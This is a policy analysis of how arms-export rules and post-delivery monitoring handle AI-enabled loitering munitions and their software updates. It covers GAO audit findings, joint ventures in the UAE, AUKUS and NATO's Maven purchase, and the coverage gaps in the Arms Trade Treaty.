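The State Department must investigate suspected violations and report the serious ones to Congress. GAO reviewed how the department did this for transfers between governments from 2019 to early 2025. It analysed a DSCA list of 158 incidents, examined 12 cases more closely, interviewed officials at ten embassies and visited five countries.

The State Department had no fixed procedure or deadlines for investigations. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 were more than three years old. For 76 of the 158 incidents, DSCA's list contained nothing about the status or findings of an investigation. In one case, an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The list gave the missile's serial number, but the case was closed, and the responsible official told GAO that he hadn't investigated it. Another official could not remember a report that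 a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle.

The department has reported three violations to Congress since 2019. It could not show that it had decided whether more than 150 other incidents met the legal test for reporting. The government approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries in GAO's closer review while their cases were under investigation. Some of the incidents were probably minor, and an open case does not prove a violation. But officials can hardly take a buyer's record into account when that record is incomplete. The department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which include clearer guidance on what embassy staff should report.

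In one investigation, the department confirmed an unauthorised transfer, paused aid to the country involved and redirected millions of dollars. In another, it confirmed that a country had moved American fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved.

In the case most relevant to autonomy, a country may have used an aircraft for an unauthorised purpose. The State Department decided that this was not a violation because the sale agreement had not clearly defined limits on the aircraft's use. By the same reasoning, if an agreement doesn't restrict a loitering munition's autonomous mode, a crew that uses that mode against a lawful target would not violate the agreement, and embassy staff would have nothing to report.

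GAO concluded in 2022 that Golden Sentry's checks were not designed to detect weapons used for unauthorised purposes. It recommended that the Pentagon and the State Department evaluate the programme, but they had not done so by December 2025. The State Department set up a separate process in 2023 for reports that foreign forces had harmed civilians with American weapons. Its first stage includes establishing whether an American weapon was involved, but GAO's outline of the process does not include finding out which mode the crew had selected.

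### European checks

European governments focus mostly on the licensing decision and the buyer's written assurances, and only a few, including Germany and Switzerland, also send inspectors after delivery. Switzerland has done so for more than a decade. Germany began in 2017 and has concentrated on small arms such as rifles and pistols. In both countries' programmes, as in the enhanced American one, inspectors mainly confirm that the buyer named on the licence still has the weapons. German visits are much rarer than Golden Sentry's yearly counts, and checks on small arms would not normally cover the Helsing drones in Ukraine that Germany has paid for.

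### A hundred munitions, from delivery to use

Even enhanced monitoring records little about software. Suppose a country buys 100 loitering munitions through the US government and later goes to war. The munitions are on the enhanced list, and everyone follows the rules.

| Step | In the monitoring record | Missing from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment | 100 serial numbers | Software version |
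| First inventory, month 2 | 100 munitions present, storeroom secure | Whether the crew can select an autonomous mode |
| Training, month 5 | Six expended | Settings used, and who received the video |
| Software update, month 8 | Probably nothing | The munitions can now attack without an operator's approval |
| Yearly inventory, month 14 | 94 munitions present, storeroom secure | Any sign that they work differently |
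| Combat, months 15–17 | 60 expended, three lost | Targets, attack mode, and whether anyone approved each strike |
| Next inventory, month 26 | 31 munitions present, storeroom secure | Whether the buyer has shared the code |

The audits describe a database that records each item's serial number, transfer and inventory dates, legal route of transfer and status. None of them mentions a field for software version, attack mode or permitted targets. Some of this information may be in the sale agreement or the manufacturer's files. An official could also add it in a comment, but only if they knew to ask for it.

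Inspectors would have no reason to notice the update in month 8, though it would be the most important event in the weapons' service life. DSCA's manual requires officials to report signs that a recipient has tampered with a weapon or reverse-engineered it. One embassy official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and looked for tampering if one was broken. But checking seals wouldn't reveal new software installed through the operator's control unit, and an update supplied by the manufacturer might not involve tampering at all.

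Sharing the software would be even harder to detect. American rules require consent for passing on technical data as well as weapons, so sharing it with another country without permission would break them. But copying the software leaves the original in place, so the inspectors would still count 31 munitions.

Under routine monitoring alone, there might also be no record of what happened to the same munitions. GAO looked at used American equipment in five countries, nearly all of it under routine monitoring, and found the status field empty for every item in its sample. The database would probably show how many munitions were sold and include a form if an official had seen some of them. After the war, nobody could tell from it whether the buyer had fired the munitions, sold them or left them in a depot.

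### Conditions that could cover software

The cheapest improvement would be for inspectors to identify a munition's software when they check its serial number. The supplier could calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, for the approved version. An inspector could then compare it with the hash of the installed version. Embassy staff would need training and equipment, and the munition would need a trustworthy way to report its software, since altered code could display the old hash. Buyers should find this check easier to accept than the other conditions discussed here because it would not restrict what they do in combat.

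Requiring signed updates would go further. The supplier would cryptographically sign each new version, and the weapon would not run software without that signature. The buyer could not add its own autonomous mode or one bought from a third company without replacing the computer or breaking its protection. This requirement would have to apply before the supplier handed over any source code. Iran handed over source code for the Shahed.

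The main objection to signed updates is delay. In a war like Ukraine's, where jamming changes quickly, crews could die waiting for a foreign official to approve a fix. A supplier could let the buyer sign changes to radios and navigation but keep control over changes to target selection. That division is sensible in principle but hard to maintain in a drone that uses the same camera and processor for navigation and targeting.

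Software signatures also do not restrain the supplier. An American company could sign an update that removes the need for the operator's approval, and the weapon would accept it. To prevent this, the export licence or sale agreement would need to require a new government review of any update that changes the operator's role. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires such reviews only for weapons that American forces use.

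Logged settings would help most after a disputed strike. A supplier could require the operator's control unit to keep a time-stamped log of the settings, the software version and each approval. Such a log might have settled the Kargu-2 dispute in Libya. It couldn't show how carefully the operator had looked at the video, but an approval half a second after the software's suggestion would be a strong hint that the operator had barely looked.

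Armies have good reasons to dislike these logs. An enemy that captured a control unit could use them to learn where troops launched from and how they fight. Encryption would reduce that risk, but not the political objection that a foreign government could use the data to judge, or even help prosecute, the buyer's soldiers. The buyer could keep the logs itself and agree to release the relevant entries after a credible report of an unlawful strike. This would depend on the buyer's honesty, as Ukraine's own inventories do, but deleting an entry would at least leave a suspicious gap.

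Geographic limits are less promising. Software would block attacks outside an agreed area, which might reassure a supplier that fears its weapons will cross a border. The United States reportedly set a partial precedent when it altered the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine in 2022 so that they could not fire long-range missiles. But a geographic limit works only if the weapon can determine its location, and jamming or false satellite signals could block a legitimate attack or allow a forbidden one. An enemy who learned the boundary could also shelter outside the permitted area. For a short-range munition such as the Switchblade, the crew's position already limits where it can strike. A geographic limit would make more sense for the longer-range Harop, but it would not control how the weapon chooses targets inside the area.

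Suppliers already have some power to withdraw support. Between April and June 2026, American-supported repairs returned 108 pieces of Ukrainian equipment to full working order, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. Most were artillery or air-defence systems, and only one was a drone. Refusing repairs would therefore put much less pressure on a loitering-munition unit than on an artillery brigade. Refusing software updates could have more effect if the enemy kept changing its jamming.

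Russian forces lost access to the Starlink satellite network in February 2026, which disrupted their command and helped Ukraine retake some territory in small counter-attacks. American military intelligence judged that Russia had largely restored its command and control by the end of June. This suggests that withdrawing a service can do damage within weeks, but that a capable army may find a substitute within months. Withdrawal is also too slow to stop a particular strike.

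A remote shut-off would be faster, but it would make weapons much harder to sell. Any channel that let the supplier disable a weapon would be an obvious target for enemy hackers, and buyers would worry that a new government in Washington might use it against them. In 2025, rumours that the United States could switch off F-35 fighters caused alarm in Europe, although the Pentagon denied that such a switch existed. The fear of losing support is reasonable after the pauses in American deliveries to Ukraine that year, and it gives wealthy buyers another reason to use several suppliers.

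Buyers might also oppose signed updates, fearing that a supplier that controls the signatures could refuse to issue them. A sale agreement could reduce this risk by guaranteeing security and anti-jamming fixes for a fixed number of years and allowing suspension only for specified violations. Washington would then have to investigate suspected violations promptly and record its findings, which the State Department has so far often failed to do.

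## Joint development, local production and shared software

A buyer that fears losing a supplier's updates can try to become a partner in a joint programme. It may then get the means to change the weapons and build more of them, in addition to the finished munitions, manual and some training that come with an ordinary sale. This access makes it easier for the buyer to find out what the software does, but the supplier has a harder time controlling where the weapons go.

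### What partners share

The software in an AI-enabled weapon starts as source code, the instructions that programmers write. Buyers normally receive a compiled version, which a computer can run but an engineer can't easily read or alter. The part that recognises targets is a trained model, a file of numbers that a computer has adjusted using training data, typically thousands of images in which somebody has marked the tanks and trucks. A partner with only the model can run it and perhaps adjust it. A partner that also has the data can train a new model and check which objects the old one was never trained on, such as tractors.

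Test methods attract less attention but may be as valuable. A partner can use a record of the conditions in which a model failed to judge when not to trust it, though an enemy who obtained that record could learn how to fool the model. Engineers also gain knowledge that isn't in the drawings, including which designs they tried and abandoned.

American export rules cover most of this, at least on paper:

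| What passes | Treatment under American military export rules | What the supplier can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Needs approval if written for a weapon | Later versions |
| Trained model | Generally treated like other weapon software | Retraining |
| Training data | Depends on the content: a seeker's recordings of tanks may need approval, ordinary street photographs don't | New recordings |
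| Test methods | Need approval if specific to a weapon | Later results |
| Engineers' skill | Teaching it counts as a "defense service" and needs approval | Its own engineers' time |

An American company that wants a foreign partner to make a weapon normally needs government approval for the manufacturing agreement, which lists the countries where the partner may sell. European control lists also cover military software and technology. These controls are hard to enforce because an AI model fits on a laptop and the supplier can't recall a copy. Skills are even harder to control, since an engineer who learned to test a seeker on a joint project may not be breaking any rule by using the same methods on a purely national one. Iran kept almost no control over the Shahed once Russia had the code, the drawings and trained staff.

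### Anduril and EDGE in the Emirates

The UAE wants to make weapons as well as buy them. In November 2025 Anduril, the American maker of Taiwan's Altius munitions, and EDGE, an Emirati defence group, announced a venture, the EDGE–Anduril Production Alliance. The companies describe it as jointly owned in a release carried by Zawya, *EDGE Group and Anduril Industries to form landmark UAE-US joint venture*, but they have not published how ownership is divided.

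The first product of the joint venture between Anduril and EDGE is the Omen, a drone about three metres tall that takes off standing on its tail, then flies like an aeroplane. The UAE has ordered 50, at an undisclosed price. EDGE is investing nearly $200 million, on top of the $850 million that Anduril says it has spent, and the companies plan to reach full-rate production by the end of 2028. The venture will build drones in the Emirates for the UAE and "other allies", while Anduril will build any American orders in Ohio, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril, EDGE ink joint venture for drone sales* (2025).

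The Omen may not be a weapon, since the companies advertise it for maritime surveillance, resupply, air-defence sensing and relaying communications. However, EX2's *Anduril unveils Omen AAV, forms JV with EDGE Group in UAE* reports that it can also carry strike payloads. Anduril's Lattice software will let several Omens coordinate their routes, share sensor data and change their behaviour during a flight. These functions don't include choosing targets, but armed Omens could use them to coordinate an attack.

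The legal treatment of the software could matter more than the aircraft. According to Valpolini's *EDGE and Anduril join forces to widen commercial footprint*, neither the basic airframe nor the core of Lattice is a military item, because the sensitive parts are in the payloads. Breaking Defense similarly describes the Omen as dual-use, with American and Emirati export controls applying if it carries military mission systems. This probably overstates how freely it could be exported without those systems, since the US Commerce Department also controls many civilian goods with military uses, and some of its rules cover foreign-made products that use American technology. Those rules are generally looser, though. If the classification holds, the autonomy software would be less strictly controlled than the military payloads, and a customer could buy the aircraft and its software for civilian work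 and then seek a military payload from another supplier.

Kuwait is getting Lattice in a more conventional way, by buying a system to use. In June 2026 the State Department approved a $1.98 billion sale of Anduril's counter-drone equipment that includes Lattice command-and-control software, as Binnie reported in *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait* (2026). EDGE, by contrast, gets access to a continuously updated version of Lattice for the venture's products, including existing ones that the partners bring into it.

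The companies expect to export the Omen to "regional and international customers", but they have not published any re-export terms. When they announced the venture, they were still settling the details and needed approvals from both governments. Anduril's best leverage probably comes from supplying the updates. It would lose some of that leverage if Emirati engineers learned to write updates themselves, and the company is setting up a research and development centre of more than 4,500 square metres in the UAE.

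### MBDA's Diamond

The second Emirati project is plainly a weapon, a loitering munition with a diamond-shaped wing called the Diamond. On June 18, 2026, the European missile maker MBDA and the French drone company Fly-R signed a contract to develop it in the UAE and prepare it for mass production. According to MBDA's press release, which Naval News published as *MBDA and Fly-R Launch Co-development Contract* (2026), the Diamond launches from a tube, flies for up to an hour and can attack vehicles, boats and buildings up to 50 kilometres away. An MBDA manager named the UAE Navy as the customer in Shephard's *Locally produced loitering munition destined for UAE Navy, says MBDA* (2026).

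MBDA appears to have kept more formal control than Anduril. The new Emirati company that will do the work is a wholly owned MBDA subsidiary, according to Defcros News' *MBDA Expands UAE Presence with New Fully-Owned Subsidiary and Tawazun Partnership* (2025). MBDA integrates the weapon, Fly-R supplies the airframe, and a local partner could supply some subsystems (Valpolini, *MBDA cooperation with a UAE partner generates a Diamond Shaped loitering munition*, 2025).

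Ownership doesn't prevent the transfer of know-how, which is the purpose of this project. Emirati engineers and technicians will join the development team, supported by a missile engineering centre that MBDA opened in Abu Dhabi in 2023. The Tawazun Council, the Emirati body behind the project, says its partnerships support technology transfer and "the development of national competencies", according to FORCE's *Tawazun and MBDA Announce Strategic Projects to Support Localisation of Defence Technology*. Tawazun also plans an Emirati factory for thermal batteries, which power a missile's electronics in flight, according to Army Recognition's *France's MBDA teams with United Arab Emirates to locally produce loitering munitions* (2025). With a local supply of these batteries, there would be one fewer part that foreign governments could withhold.

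MBDA describes the Diamond as "remotely-controlled" but also advertises "advanced artificial intelligence (AI) functions" without explaining them. These functions could keep the munition on a target the operator has marked, or search for targets. Since the weapon isn't finished, it matters more who will be able to change the functions once the Emirati team knows the code. MBDA and the UAE have not said publicly, and they have not published any terms for re-export. France normally makes foreign buyers promise not to pass on weapons without its consent, but it isn't clear how such a promise would apply to munitions that never leave a French factory.

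### The evidence from Sudan

The war in Sudan makes re-export terms very important in the Emirates. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been fighting the Sudanese army since April 2023. A UN arms embargo has covered Darfur, in western Sudan, since long before the war.

In January 2024, UN experts monitoring that embargo said there were credible accusations that cargo flights from the UAE were bringing weapons to the RSF through eastern Chad. In May 2025, Amnesty International identified Chinese-made guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them. The howitzers were particularly strong evidence, because the UAE was the only country known to have imported that model from China.

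The evidence about drones is less direct, because satellite images can show that drones are on an airfield but not who paid for them. Zaidan (2026), in *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi*, writes that Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab reported six Chinese-made long-range drones at the RSF-held airport of Nyala in April 2025. He blames the UAE for supplying the RSF with advanced drone technology and links the drones at Nyala to the attacks on Port Sudan the following month, although he acknowledges that the types used in the attacks are disputed. He also writes that the drones could reach Port Sudan from Nyala, but he gives their range as 250 kilometres and the cities are about 1,500 kilometres apart. The figure may be the range of the radio link rather than the flight range, or the attackers may have used another drone or a closer base.

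In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that foreign weapons, technology, fighters and supply networks were helping to sustain Sudan's war, according to Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026). The UAE rejected the allegations against it, saying it had supplied no arms and complied fully with sanctions (Ata, *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*, 2026). In October, Britain called for the release of a further UN experts' report on Darfur. An adviser to Sudan's army-led government replied that Britain was still licensing military exports to a country accused of arming the RSF, according to a Sudanese state news agency report carried by allAfrica, *UK Call to Publish Darfur Experts' Report Raises Questions Over Military Exports* (2026). The adviser speaks for one side in the war, but it is fair to ask about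 the licences.

On this evidence, weapons probably passed from the UAE to the RSF, but it is less certain that the UAE supplied any particular drone. UN investigators had already found that the UAE broke the embargo on Libya. Drones killed more than 1,100 civilians in Sudan between January and June 2026, about 80 per cent of all recorded civilian deaths, according to UN figures that Zaidan cites. The army has foreign drones too, including Turkish Akıncıs. allAfrica's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Finds Drone Warfare and External Networks* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both sides had seriously violated the laws of war in their drone operations.

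This evidence should affect how Washington and Paris license the Omen and the Diamond, though none of it involves either system, because local production changes what a supplier can do about diversion. When an imported howitzer turns up in Darfur, its maker can match it to a delivery and refuse to send more. Munitions built in Abu Dhabi reach the UAE's forces without crossing a border, and a state that passed some on could replace them from its own factory.

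One advantage of local production for the supplier is that, if MBDA runs the plant, its managers will know how many Diamonds it makes, which is more than an embassy learns from routine monitoring. That helps only as long as MBDA stays in charge and reports what it sees. The French and American governments have the most influence before the factory opens, when they can still set the sales territory, require a count of what the UAE's forces hold, and keep an essential part or the updates under foreign control.

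### AUKUS

The United States, Britain and Australia share military technology under AUKUS, their 2021 security pact. The pact is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but a second part, called Pillar II, covers AI, autonomy and other technologies.

Since September 1, 2024, approved companies and agencies have been able to move most American military goods, software and technical data among the United States, Britain and Australia without a separate licence. Britain and Australia adopted matching exemptions. Some sensitive technologies and all transfers outside the group still need a licence. Older treaties had already exempted some defence goods, as Goussac and Boulanin (2026) note in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for SIPRI.

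Before Washington granted the exemption, it had to find that its partners' export controls were comparable to its own. Australia tightened its law, making it an offence to give controlled technology to many foreigners from outside the three countries, even within Australia. The three governments therefore made transfers easier within the group while restricting transfers outside it. The UAE venture has no such shared system, so the two governments must set re-export limits in individual approvals.

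The exemption also removes one chance to ask whether a new version of the software reduces the human operator's role, because a licensing officer no longer examines each transfer within the group. Australia and Britain must catch such changes in their own reviews.

AUKUS held its first trial of AI and autonomy at Upavon in southern England in April 2023. A mixed group of drones and ground vehicles from the three countries searched for military targets, including armoured vehicles, and tracked them in real time. Britain's defence ministry announced that the teams had exchanged AI models between countries and retrained models while the drones were flying, and called both world firsts. Exchanging models lets one country's drones use recognition software that another country trained, perhaps on vehicles the first country's army has never filmed. Retraining in flight lets engineers add a new target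 during a mission instead of waiting weeks for an update.

Later in 2023, a trial in South Australia exposed robotic ground vehicles to electronic attack, laser attack and navigation interference to find out where they were vulnerable. In August 2024, British, American and Australian teams tested AI-enabled drones together on Salisbury Plain in England, aiming to shorten the time between finding a target and responding to it.

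The governments have mostly announced that the technology worked. They don't appear to have published error rates, such as how often a model trained in one country misidentified a vehicle when it ran on another's drone. The trials show that partners can share trained models during an operation, which an ordinary sale would rarely allow. All three trials took place before the 2024 exemption came into force, so they provide little evidence of its value.

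### When the autonomy comes from a third country

In September 2026 the Israeli company UVision, which makes the Hero loitering munitions, agreed to fit its weapons with autonomy software from the Estonian company LendurAI for the armed forces of an unnamed NATO member. LendurAI will write the software, based on its Neocortex platform, and UVision will integrate it, according to Israel National News' *Israel's loitering munition waits to strike, now with a NATO connection* (2026). The companies have not disclosed the deal's value or the number and model of the munitions.

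They describe the benefits as more resilient navigation, better odds of completing the mission and "more advanced assistance" for operators. Some Heroes can already stay locked on a marked target, so the new software might only help them fly through jamming, or it might also suggest targets.

The arrangement spreads responsibility across several governments. Estonia would normally license the software and Israel the finished munition. Neither licensing office necessarily reviews the whole weapon, since the Estonians may see a navigation program and the Israelis may see a familiar munition with a new component. The buyer is the only party certain to receive the combination, and it may have the least access to the code. If the weapon strikes the wrong vehicle, UVision could blame LendurAI's model, and LendurAI could blame how UVision connected the model to the camera. A contract could prevent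 this dispute by making one company responsible for how the complete munition performs.

The deal also shows how a buyer can change the supplier of a weapon's autonomy software without changing the weapon. That could make the buyer less dependent on the manufacturer, but it would weaken any promise about human control that the manufacturer made when it obtained its export licence.

### NATO's purchase of Maven

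In 2025, NATO bought targeting software, the Maven Smart System, with no weapon included. Its communications agency signed the contract with Palantir, an American software company, on March 25 and announced it in April. NATO took about six months from stating its requirement to acquiring the system, and called the purchase one of the fastest in its history. It did not disclose the price.

Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other reports, uses machine learning to pick out objects of military interest, and displays them for staff who plan operations. NATO bought it for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters in Belgium that runs the alliance's military operations. People decide what to attack, and member states own the aircraft and artillery that carry out the strikes.

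The software can still influence far more strikes than a single munition can. If it misses a hospital or ranks an empty depot as an urgent target, the same error could reach planners using many countries' weapons. An officer who approves each strike formally remains in control, but may see only the candidate targets and evidence the system displays. This matters less if staff check the original images, but NATO has published little about whether they do.

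A supplier government would learn almost nothing about Maven from post-delivery checks designed for weapons, because there are no munitions to count. But Palantir probably keeps more influence than most arms makers, because the system needs regular updates and technical support. The main risk for NATO is depending on one American company in a crisis, rather than losing equipment.

### The buyer's legal review

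Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state that imports a weapon must carry out this review as well as the state that designed it, because the two may have signed different treaties and may plan to use the weapon in different places.

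This matters in the arms trade because several large suppliers, including the United States, Israel, Türkiye and Iran, are not parties to the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The UAE is a party, so it has to review the Diamond regardless of what MBDA or France has concluded.

The legal review works best for a product that stays the same. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol doesn't define "new", so it is unclear when an update makes a weapon new enough to need another review. Correcting the spelling in a menu shouldn't require one, but it would be hard to justify skipping the review for an update that removes the need for an operator's approval.

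Retraining is a difficult case because the description of an update may not show its effects. Suppose a munition's first model mistakes 5 of 1,000 civilian lorries for military ones. The supplier retrains it to recognise tanks under snow, and the new model mistakes 40. The target types and the operator's controls haven't changed, but the weapon is now eight times as likely to propose a civilian lorry as a target. A buyer could detect this by running every new version on the same set of test images before installing it. The images would have to include places where the buyer expects to fight, and the supplier shouldn't be able to train on them. There is no time for such a test when engineers retrain a model in flight, as at Upavon, so the buyer would have to decide beforehand which changes to allow during a mission.

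It is less clear whether Maven needs a review. Goussac and Boulanin note that not every military AI system counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. A program that orders spare parts surely doesn't, but the case is much stronger for one that proposes targets, since it can affect who is attacked even though it carries no explosive. NATO is not a party to the protocol, so the duty would fall on the member states that are.

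Some buyers are trying to review products and still acquire them quickly. Ukraine's Brave1 programme lets military units choose from more than 1,000 products in an online marketplace. It reportedly checks whether the products comply with the laws of war, but few details about how are public. In November 2025 Britain started a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which tests models against its defence ministry's standards for performance, reliability and security. Shared test centres of this kind might suit smaller buyers, which are unlikely to have enough specialists of their own.

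### Terms to put in the contract

Goussac and Boulanin argue that states should settle these matters when they buy, because safeguards may be hard to add to a finished system. Before inviting bids, a military should turn its principles into requirements that it can test and enforce. For example, "reliable" could become a maximum error rate, with an agreed method for measuring it.

They propose that the contract itself specify what the supplier must deliver and prove, including its test results, and who is accountable for particular risks and failures. It should also require repeat assessments as the AI changes, and require the supplier to share the documents needed for a legal review. In the UVision deal, those terms would give the buyer LendurAI's test results, name the company responsible for the complete munition, and require a new assessment when Neocortex changed significantly.

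The proposals are sensible but general. The report doesn't set an acceptable error rate or define how large a change should trigger a fresh assessment. It acknowledges that commercial secrecy limits what suppliers will reveal, and says buyers need a way to test suppliers' claims independently. Ukraine's experience with Helsing drones supports this, since they reportedly did far worse at the front than in the company's trials.

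Arguello (2026) argues in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* that the urgent challenge for most states is to buy and operate military AI without becoming dependent on suppliers. She wants buyers to plan for audits, incident reporting and secure decommissioning. Decommissioning is easy to neglect, so a contract should settle who deletes the buyer's data when the service ends and whether the buyer's munitions will still work without the supplier's servers.

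How many of these terms a buyer gets will depend on its bargaining power. The UAE can offer a factory, an order for 50 aircraft and $200 million, and can reasonably ask for code and test data in return. A poorer state buying a few dozen munitions may have to accept the standard contract. Suppliers could help by giving every buyer's legal reviewers supervised access to test results and parts of the code, without handing over copies. This would give the buyer enough information to judge the weapon without requiring the supplier to give away the means to build it.

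## What the Arms Trade Treaty covers

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) is the first global treaty on the trade in conventional arms. Each member state must judge how a buyer might use a weapon before allowing its export. The treaty's duties fall on the exporting state, whatever terms the buyer was able to negotiate with the company. The treaty doesn't mention autonomy, AI or software. It covers an autonomous weapon only if the weapon fits one of eight categories, seven of which date from 1991.

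The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on April 2, 2013, with Iran, North Korea and Syria voting against it. *Arms Trade Treaty*, a United Nations history of the negotiations, says agreement was never certain. The treaty took effect on December 24, 2014.

### What each article requires

Article 2 of *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) lists battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and missile launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Article 3 extends some of the treaty's duties to munitions that a listed weapon fires, launches or delivers. Article 4 does the same for parts and components, but only if the exporter sends them "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a listed weapon.

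Article 4 covers exports like the drone kits that Iran supplied under its contract with the Alabuga factory, but not the blueprints, source code and training that came with them. Neither Iran nor Russia has joined the treaty.

Munitions and parts carry fewer duties than complete weapons:

| Duty | Listed weapons | Munitions | Parts and components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse prohibited transfers (Article 6) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
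| Assess the risks before export (Article 7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Act against diversion (Article 11) | Yes | No | No |
| Keep records and report each year (Articles 12 and 13) | Yes | No | No |

Under Article 5, each party must keep a national control list of goods that need a licence. For the first seven categories, the list must cover at least what the UN Register of Conventional Arms described when the treaty took effect. The General Assembly set up this voluntary register in 1991, and 175 states have reported to it at least once, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Later changes to the Register's wording do not raise the treaty's minimum. Article 5 encourages but does not require parties to control more than the minimum.

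Article 6 contains the absolute prohibitions. A party may not authorise a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or its other treaty commitments. Nor may it authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. Knowledge is a demanding standard, and few governments will admit that they knew how the weapons would be used.

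If Article 6 doesn't rule out an export, Article 7 requires a risk assessment. The exporting state considers whether the weapon would undermine peace and security, and whether anyone could use it to commit or facilitate terrorism, organised crime, or a serious violation of human rights or the laws of war. It then looks for measures that would reduce the risk. If an "overriding risk" remains, the state must refuse the licence.

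The treaty does not define "overriding". Switzerland declared when it ratified the treaty that it would refuse an export if harm was more likely than not, even after precautions, while New Zealand reads the word as "substantial". European Union rules require members to refuse an export when there is a "clear risk", which seems to be a lower threshold for refusal.

Autonomy can affect this assessment only indirectly. Lawyers generally use "serious violation" to mean a war crime, which requires intent or at least recklessness, so it is not necessarily a serious violation when a munition hits a bus that its software misidentified as a troop carrier. The case for a serious violation is stronger if the buyer plans to use the munition in towns and knows that its software can't tell the two apart. The treaty doesn't require a licensing officer to ask about this, but an officer who did could demand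 signed updates or logged settings as risk-reducing measures under Article 7.

Article 7 also encourages a state to reassess a licence when it learns something new. At a meeting in March 2026, Control Arms, a coalition of campaign groups, used the example of Sudan to argue that open-ended licences are inconsistent with this provision. No delegation responded. This would be the natural provision to apply to a weapon that changes after its sale, but reassessment can affect only deliveries, spare parts and support that the exporter has yet to provide.

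Article 11 requires parties to prevent diversion. Before an export, they must assess the risk that the weapons will end up with someone other than the buyer. They can ask for assurances, set up joint programmes with the buyer or refuse the sale. If they detect a diversion, they must take "appropriate measures", such as warning other states or opening an investigation. The treaty has no inspectors and leaves enforcement to national law.

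### Gifts and loans

Article 2 of the Arms Trade Treaty defines a transfer as export, import, transit, trans-shipment or brokering. The treaty does not mention gifts or loans, but a missile shipped across a border has been exported whether or not anyone paid for it. Switzerland and Liechtenstein have formally declared that they read the treaty as covering gifts, loans and leases.

Article 2 of the treaty exempts weapons that a state moves abroad for its own use and continues to own. This is the treaty's only exemption in this area, and the drafters would hardly have needed it if the treaty covered only sales. A loaned weapon isn't exempt, because the borrower uses it even though the lender still owns it.

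A government that wanted to exclude its military aid from the treaty could argue that the text refers throughout to "international trade". That reading is weak, and it would also exclude most of the major arms that Ukraine has received since 2022. The exemption could be easier to abuse. Türkiye said its TB2s in Mogadishu were at a Turkish base for Turkish use, which closely matches the exemption's terms.

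### Classifying a Harop

The Harop clearly falls within the Register's missile category, which includes rockets and ballistic or cruise missiles that can deliver a warhead at least 25 kilometres. The category also includes remotely piloted vehicles with those characteristics, and an American export rule reproduced by CustomsMobile closely follows this wording. The Harop carries a warhead of at least 16 kilograms for at least 200 kilometres, eight times the minimum range.

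A state might prefer to list the Harop as an uncrewed combat aircraft. The Register now names those explicitly, as UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* explains, and defines the fixed-wing kind as aircraft designed to engage targets with missiles, bombs or "other weapons of destruction". That definition fits a TB2 better than the Harop, which is itself the weapon. Either way, the Harop is a listed weapon, so the exporter has the same duties under Articles 6, 7, 11 and 13.

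The Harpy also belongs in the missile category. "Remotely piloted" is an awkward description because nobody steers it, but "cruise missile" is a reasonable one. A tank with an automatic turret likewise still counts as a tank, so autonomy alone doesn't take a weapon out of the treaty.

Israel hasn't ratified the treaty, so it has none of these duties when it exports a Harop. But a buyer that is a party to the treaty does have some duties. South Korea, which bought the Harpy, would have to report a new import.

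### Classifying a munition that a soldier can carry

Whether the treaty covers a small loitering munition depends on the weapon's range, its launcher and how a government interprets the text. The Kargu-2's range of 10 kilometres is well below the missile threshold, while the Switchblade 300's range of about 30 kilometres is just above it.

Three other routes might bring the Kargu-2 under the treaty. The first is the Register's entry for uncrewed rotary-wing aircraft that have an integrated aiming system and employ anti-armour or air-to-surface weapons. A state could argue that the Kargu-2's built-in warhead is such a weapon, though the wording seems to describe an aircraft that fires a separate weapon.

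A Switchblade might also fall under the category of small arms and light weapons, which includes portable launchers for anti-tank missiles. It leaves its tube in much the same way as those missiles. If the tube is a light weapon, the aircraft inside is its munition, and the duties on diversion and reporting no longer apply to the aircraft. A Kargu-2 is harder to classify this way because it takes off on its own rotors.

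The last route to coverage is Article 3, which depends on what launches the munition. STM is adapting the Kargu for launch from a European customer's armoured vehicles. A Kargu fired from an armoured combat vehicle is plainly a munition launched by a listed weapon. The same aircraft carried in a soldier's backpack, with the same warhead and software, may not be covered at all.

A software update could also extend a munition's range past the 25-kilometre threshold. The Kargu-2 can fly for half an hour, so its radio link probably limits its range more than its battery does. An update that let it keep flying without the link might bring it into the missile category, but only if the exporting government noticed the change and reclassified it.

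A cautious government can avoid these questions by putting every loitering munition on its national control list, but the treaty can also plausibly be read to let governments export them with little scrutiny.

### Classifying a software update

Suppose a state exports a drone that has a camera and is operated by a person. Two years later, the manufacturer sends a software update that enables the drone to recognise vehicles and propose them as targets.

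A software update for a drone the buyer already owns is not a listed weapon under Article 2, and it isn't a munition under Article 3 because no weapon fires or delivers it. Even if software counts as a component, Article 4 covers only exports that provide the capability to assemble a weapon, and the buyer's drone is already complete. The treaty therefore doesn't require a licence or a risk assessment for the update, and it won't appear in an annual report.

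If the manufacturer instead installs the software on a new batch of drones before shipping them, the exporting state must assess the complete drones, including their ability to recognise targets. A supplier could therefore get a simple version through the assessment, sell it and add the sensitive functions later. National law may well close this gap, but the treaty doesn't require it to.

### Was the list out of date from the start?

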